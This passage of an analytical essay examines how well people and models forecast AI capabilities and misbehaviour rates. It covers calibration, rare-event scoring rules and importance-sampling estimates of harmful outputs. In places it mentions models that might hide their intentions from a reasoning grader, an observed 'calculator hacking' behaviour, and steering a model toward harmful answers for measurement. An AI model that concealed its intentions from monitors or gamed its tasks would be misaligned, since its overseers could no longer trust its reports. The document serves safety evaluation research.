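This doesn't necessarily show overoptimism, because somebody selected the cases after seeing how they ended. A well-calibrated forecaster who gave every run an 80% chance of improving would also have forecast a gain on every run that stayed flat. We also need to know how often the models forecast a gain on runs that did improve. If that figure is also around 80%, they can't tell the two kinds of run apart. If it is close to 100%, they can to some extent, and the problem is mostly that they expect too many gains.

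The models did better when they saw all the runs on a task together. They forecast the typical final score about as well as a simple statistical method (a skill of about 0.33 for each), but they were better at ranking tasks by how much improvement was still to come. The rank correlation was 0.72 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.69 for Claude Opus 5, against 0.54 for the best of the simpler methods. That ranking can help someone decide where to send the next agents, even if the predicted amounts of improvement are wrong.

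### People forecasting what models can do

People have mostly forecast what models can do rather than how they choose to act. An early public example is *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023), a quiz by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini in which players state the probability that GPT-4 will answer a question correctly. The quiz covers GPT-4 as it was at launch, and Carlini warns that later models probably behave very differently. The site uses the logarithmic score with natural logarithms, so a player who always says 50% scores 0.69.

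Carlini's results page separates calibration from resolution quite well for a game. It shows players how overconfident they were and plots the probabilities they gave for tasks that GPT-4 solved and for tasks it didn't. One player was 99.9% sure on 13 of the 28 questions and right on ten of those. The three mistakes make up 60% of the player's total loss. Replacing each 99.9% with 77%, the share that came true, would cut the average loss from 1.23 to 0.74. That is still worse than always saying 50%, because the player favored the wrong outcome on ten of the other 15 questions, which this change doesn't affect.

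Other players' average loss was above 0.69 on 26 of the 28 questions. That suggests widespread overconfidence, but if one player in ten is certain and wrong, that is enough to add 0.69 to the average. The site invites players to send in questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses. If Carlini chose his own questions that way, the quiz would make people look worse at forecasting GPT-4 than they are on ordinary questions.

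A larger record comes from a survey that asked 421 people what would happen in AI during 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the results. The last column of the table, which Epoch AI doesn't give, shows the median forecast's skill relative to a forecast of no change, calculated from absolute errors. Where the starting score rose when OpenAI announced its o3 model, the table uses the higher score.

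| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
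| Annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 0.44 |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | −6.9 |

A forecast of no change is an easy reference to beat on benchmark scores, because nobody expected the scores to stay the same. A trend line would be a fairer reference. On public concern, the no-change forecast did much better than the forecasters.

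The near-perfect median forecast for FrontierMath also combines two groups whose errors were in opposite directions. Epoch AI reports that the median was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 came out and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards.

Forecasters can err because they share a bias or because they can't tell which results will move. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, they were fairly good at telling which would move most. They expected the biggest gains on OSWorld and Cybench, and those two did gain the most. They got the order of the other two wrong, but their forecast gains for those were almost equal (16.3 and 16 points). A random ordering would do this well one time in six, so four benchmarks can't prove much. Forecasters had more trouble with the size of the gains. Cybench, for example, gained 47 points, while the median forecast implied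 27.

The forecasts also erred in different directions, with revenue far too low and public concern far too high. Part of the revenue error came from a starting figure that was already months old, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains most of it. Correcting the next survey would require a separate adjustment for each topic, and one year provides only one outcome per topic on which to base it.

The survey also had yes/no questions on whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI says that forecasters underestimated the chance of the last increase, and their written reasons support that, but the numbers alone are weak evidence. If all three probabilities were right and the events were independent,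 three yeses would still happen about 12% of the time. The Brier score is 0.26, all of it calibration error, because the uncertainty and resolution terms are both zero when every outcome is the same.

Some people also gave ranges that they expected to contain the true value 80% of the time. Across seven questions, about 77% of 906 ranges did. People who answer the same question tend to be wrong together, so this evidence of good calibration is closer to seven independent tests than to 906. The share varied by question, from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

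Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about the same on the survey's benchmark questions as those who expected it later, and the small difference favoured the second group (p = 0.39). The benchmark record therefore gives no reason to prefer one group's date to the other's. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, which helped with the survey, notes that the median forecaster expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030, and that a naive reading of the roughly accurate benchmark forecasts would be that AI is roughly on track for that date.

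## Whether forecasts can be corrected for conditions with no record

A correction learned from past forecasts improves new ones only if the forecasters keep making the same errors. People who prioritize resolution rely on this assumption whenever a developer needs probabilities for an unreleased model. Those who prioritize calibration have a similar problem, since probabilities that matched the observed frequencies for old models may not match them for the new one.

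### What has to stay the same

A recalibrated forecast of 0.6 stays calibrated only if the event is as common among future cases that get a 0.6 as it was among past ones. Foster and Hart note that these frequencies may change over time. They can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose web browsing raises the event's rate in B's long tasks from 0.5 to 0.7, and the share of those tasks that involve browsing grows from 50% to 90%. The event's rate among the cases where B's forecast is 0.6 then rises from 0.6 to 0.68.

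Sorting tasks well by risk protects a forecaster's calibration against some changes of this kind. Suppose users start to give the model longer work, so that long tasks go from 40% to 80% of the total. The overall rate rises from 0.3 to 0.5. A's constant 0.3 is now badly miscalibrated, while B's 0.6 and 0.1 are still right. This seems to me the best argument for putting resolution first, because knowing which tasks are risky keeps B calibrated when the mix changes. But B's measured resolution falls from 0.06 to 0.04, because most tasks are now long.

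Sorting protects less when the model itself changes. Suppose the new model misbehaves half as often in every kind of task, so the rates are 0.3 and 0.05. B still separates the likely cases from the unlikely ones, but B's Brier score is 0.15, the same as for someone who says 0.3 every time. A forecaster who knew only the new overall rate would get 0.1275. Halving B's forecasts would correct them, and about 50 outcomes from the new model would be enough to notice the drop. If training had instead removed the difference between long and short tasks, no correction would make B's sorting useful. The forecaster that Levy and colleagues trained had this problem when it was first used on logic puzzles.

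A correction also works only if people keep measuring outcomes the same way. Williams and colleagues count misleading behaviour with a grader that reads the model's written reasoning, and they warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. The grader would then find fewer cases, and a correction based on its counts would lower the forecasts for a model that misleads people just as often as before. In their test on public conversations, the average error for these categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1 when the grader could not see the reasoning, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.115).

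Finally, the forecasting method has to stay the same, because each improvement makes part of its record out of date. Williams and colleagues, for example, have since replaced the software they blame for much of their simulation's error, so a correction learned from the old simulation might adjust for an error that no longer exists.

In some cases there is little or no relevant data to correct. If a new model can make payments and the old one couldn't, few of the old conversations will contain requests for payments, so replaying them won't show how the new model handles money. Williams and colleagues say their results aren't evidence that the method would still work after a step change in what a model can do.

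### A correction tried on three releases

The published rates can be used for a small test of whether a correction carries over to other conditions. Williams and colleagues give simulated and observed rates for nine categories of disallowed content at the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Dividing the observed rate by the simulated one shows how far the forecast was too low. The ratios in the table below, and everything calculated from them, are not from the paper. They are new calculations from rounded rates and need checking. The averages are geometric means, which treat forecasts of half and double the true rate as equally wrong.

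The last two columns show the error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts before and after a correction, which multiplies every forecast by 1.38, the average ratio for the first two releases together. The error is the factor by which a forecast is too high or too low.

| Category | Ratio, GPT-5.1 | Ratio, GPT-5.2 | Ratio, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 1.54 | 0.62 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 2.57 |
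| Harassment | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 1.26 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.04 | 0.73 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.13 |
| Hate | 1.88 | 0.64 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.13 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 3.85 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 2.04 |
| Sexual content | 0.82 | 2.35 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Graphic violence | 1.08 | 2.04 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.15 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 1.11 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.45 |
| Help with violent crime | 1.38 | 4.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
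| Average | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.41 |

Although the average ratio is steady, at 1.33, 1.42 and 1.34, the correction cuts the typical error only from 1.48 to 1.41. It makes three of the nine forecasts worse, including the one for violent crime, which had been exactly right. Correcting the GPT-5.2 forecasts with the GPT-5.1 average of 1.33 reduces the typical error by a similar amount, from 2.11 to 2.04.

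The average ratio is steady, but the ratios within each category vary a lot. The self-harm forecast was slightly too high for GPT-5.1, almost four times too low for GPT-5.2 and too high again for GPT-5.4. Applying one correction factor to every category could not remove much of this error. Even the best such factor for GPT-5.4, chosen with hindsight, would have left a typical error of 1.39. Giving each category its own factor, based on its two earlier ratios, would have raised the typical error to 1.62.

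Harassment is the exception, because its forecasts were too low by a similar factor each time. A correction specific to harassment would have raised the GPT-5.4 forecast from 36.5 to 68 per 100,000, close to the observed 63.4. But an analyst would have had to choose harassment in advance from nine categories with two ratios each, and hate looked almost as consistent after one release.

Chance explains some of the scatter. If the GPT-5.2 simulation used about 200,000 conversations, its self-harm forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 came from only two or three cases. A developer could reduce this noise by replaying more conversations, but she couldn't increase the number of releases in the same way.

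The correction wouldn't have fixed the forecast for calculator hacking, which is outside these nine categories. Multiplying the simulated rate of 1.7 by 1.38 gives 2.3, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 15 times as high. The 18 ratios in the earlier record all fall between 0.59 and 4.02, so they gave no reason to expect a miss that large.

The simulation's sorting held up somewhat better. It predicted the direction of change correctly for 7, 6 and 7 of the nine categories at the three releases. A common factor can't affect these predictions, because each one compares two simulated rates. However, the predicted direction for sexual content was wrong at all three releases. Three releases are too few to tell whether that error would continue, or to be confident that the other predictions would be as reliable for a model that differed more from its predecessor.

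### Behaviours too rare to appear

Some conditions lack a record because the behaviour almost never happens. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and a forecaster says it never will. The calibration error is 0.00001 squared, or 1 in 10 billion, so the forecast is almost perfectly calibrated by the usual measure.

The Brier score hardly distinguishes better forecasts from worse ones here either. Forecasting one tenth of the true rate worsens the expected score by only the square of the 0.000009 gap, about 8 in 100 billion. If another behaviour in the same record happens 30% of the time, forecasting 31% for it worsens the expected score by 1 in 10,000, a million times as much as forecasting that the dangerous instructions never appear.

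The difference between a forecast of 1 in a million and a true rate of 1 in 100,000 can decide whether a developer uses a safeguard. Suppose the safeguard costs $1 per conversation and the harm costs $500,000. Under the forecast, the expected loss without the safeguard is $0.50 per conversation, so she skips it. At the true rate, she loses $5 per conversation on average instead of the $1 she would have spent on the safeguard.

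When failures are rarer still, the wrong forecaster may score better. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a million. In that case, a forecaster who said "never" gets a perfect score, and one who gave the true rate gets a slightly worse one. A developer needs about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. People send language models billions of requests a day, and a service that handled one billion would have about 100 such failures daily.

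### Scores for rare events

One remedy is to score the ratio between the stated rate and the true one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true rate q and an estimate x is

q/x − ln(q/x) − 1

The scoring rule is proper, gives no penalty when the estimate is right, and penalizes a tenfold underestimate equally whether the true rate is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. The obvious alternative, squaring the difference between the logarithms, isn't proper. Someone who thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million should say about 5 in a million, the average of the two, but under the squared logarithmic error she expects the best score for saying 1 in a million.

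The drawback is that an estimate of zero gets an infinite loss. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a family of scores that stay finite at zero, with a setting that controls how much more heavily they penalize underestimates than overestimates. Without the small adjustment that handles zero, a setting of 0 gives the Brier score and a setting of 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. For rare events, the logarithmic score behaves like a setting of 1.

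The table gives the extra penalty for a forecast that is off by a factor of ten when the true rate is 1 in 100,000, calculated with natural logarithms and without that adjustment.

| Score | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Penalty if the true rate were ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ | A hundredth |
| Logarithmic | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | A tenth |
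| Parulekar and Liu, setting of 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | The same |
| Itakura–Saito | 6.7 | 1.4 | The same |

The logarithmic score, which OpenAI registered for its forecasts, penalises a tenfold overestimate almost five times as much as a tenfold underestimate. The Itakura–Saito loss does the reverse. All four scores are proper, but they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently. A developer who mostly fears missing a dangerous behaviour would want a score closer to the one in the last row.

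Calculating the last two scores requires knowing the true rate. They are useful for comparing methods on a test problem where brute force can find that rate, but a developer can't use them to grade a forecast about a behaviour that nobody has seen.

### What an audit can rule out

Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur above a certain rate. To set that rate, they assumed that their automated search would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. They wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which allows 0.5% for each. A behaviour with an expected count of about 20 has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. In about 700,000 conversations, 20 cases is a rate of 2.86 per 100,000, or 1 in 35,000.

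The search found nothing new, which is evidence against new behaviours more common than that. A behaviour half as common would have had about a 46% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, in which case the search might have missed it. The conclusion also depends on the search being as good as the team assumed. The only evidence for that is that it detected calculator hacking, and the team calls this evidence limited because the behaviour was fairly common.

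The limit applies to conversations after the release. Before then, the developer has only simulated replies, and usually fewer of them. By the same rule, 200,000 replies, about the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, would give a limit of 10 per 100,000. Five of the 20 known categories, including self-harm and extremism, had observed rates below that for GPT-5.4. If those five had been new kinds of misbehaviour, the developer couldn't have counted on finding them in advance.

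Williams and colleagues suggest estimating rarer failures by oversampling conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting for the oversampling. They add that this still wouldn't find failures that arise only from a new ability that the old conversations never involve.

### Estimating rates nobody has observed

Several groups have tested ways to estimate a rate that is too low to measure by counting occurrences. Wu and Hilton used very small language models, with one, two or four layers, and asked how often random text of a given kind would make a model output one particular word or word fragment. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to find the true rates and kept outputs with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, too few for most of these outputs to appear even once.

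Two of the methods use importance sampling: they search for inputs that make the output more likely, sample from those, and weight each success by how much rarer such an input is in the original text than in the sample. A third method, called Quadratic Logit Decomposition, doesn't need to find a successful input. It splits the model's internal activations from each run into two parts and recombines parts from different runs, which turns 65,000 samples into more than 4 billion artificial ones. This works if the two parts are independent.

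The table converts their squared logarithmic errors into a typical factor of error. The constant estimate is the best single number for all outputs, so it corresponds to the base-rate forecaster.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Recombining activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, each input token treated separately | 4 | 6 | 7 |
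| Importance sampling, tokens treated together | 6 | 6 | 5 |

An error of a factor of five is impressive for events this rare, but Wu and Hilton measured it after correcting the estimates. Because many of the raw estimates were zero, they fitted a curve that adjusts each method's estimates using the true rates of the other outputs in the same test. This recalibration relies on outcomes a developer would lack, so the figures mainly measure how well each method ranks outputs by rarity. Parulekar and Liu make the same objection.

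Parulekar and Liu scored the methods on the same test without the correction, and both importance sampling methods often gave exactly zero for the rarest outputs. They also added their own method, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. It starts with a population of typical activations, discards those furthest from producing the output, replaces them with altered copies of the rest, and repeats. If half are kept each round and it takes 20 rounds to reach the output, the estimated rate is about 1 in a million. When the score treated underestimates and overestimates about equally, their method beat the others on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the method that recombines activations scored best, because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method depends on a fitted description of typical activations,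 and they traced some of its worst underestimates to errors in that description.

Even the true rates are uncertain for very rare outputs, because an output with a rate of 1 in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

Importance sampling also works on larger models and whole answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single answer per request is a poor test. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

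To estimate rates of harmful answers with less compute, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sample from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose 300 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is about 6,000 times less likely under the original. The estimated rate is 300/(500 × 6,000), or 1 in 10,000. The estimate is right on average if the unsafe version can produce every answer that the original can. They ensure this by mixing in some of the original model's probabilities, or by switching back to the original after the first few words.

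The method reportedly matches brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But the brute-force estimates used 10,000 answers per request, and a harmful answer with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would be missing from a set that size 37% of the time. The comparison therefore can't confirm that the method is accurate for much rarer answers. The method also needs the model's activations and probabilities, which a developer can access but an outside auditor usually can't.

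The great advantage for a developer is that these estimates come from the new model, so they don't assume it behaves like the old one. However, they depend on how the request is worded. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the behaviour users will see.

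Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deal with this by extrapolating across requests. They measure the probability of the harmful behaviour for each of, for example, 1,000 test requests, then use the ten highest to forecast the highest probability among many more. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, implies a simple pattern if the probabilities have a suitable distribution. Suppose the highest 1% of requests start at a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the highest 0.1% at 10⁻⁵. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, and they assume it will do so again each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The worst request in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10⁻⁴·², and the worst in 100,000 about 10⁻³·⁵.

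The tests used Claude models and requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. Most of them used the probability of one specific harmful sentence as a stand-in for harmful answers in general. The reference forecast fits a normal distribution to the probabilities for all the test requests instead of only the ten highest. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

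| Forecast | Ten highest requests | Curve fitted to all requests |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 test requests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The method clearly beats its reference forecast, but its average error is still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. The errors are very uneven. The method's forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the reference forecast, which matters to a developer worried about false reassurance.

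Jones and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts could identify which of two models would be better at writing requests that provoke the behaviour, given a fixed budget. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. They were useful mainly when the gap was large, and were right 79% of the time when the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100.

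All of these tests draw the test requests and the later requests from the same source, and Jones and colleagues say they didn't study what happens when users change. People who want to misuse a model will adapt to it, so their requests are the most likely to differ from the test set. The tests also extrapolate by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for a billion requests would require running all of them. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to that scale with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But in the test with two models, the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. A correction measured at a factor of 1,000 could therefore be too small at a factor of 1,000,000.
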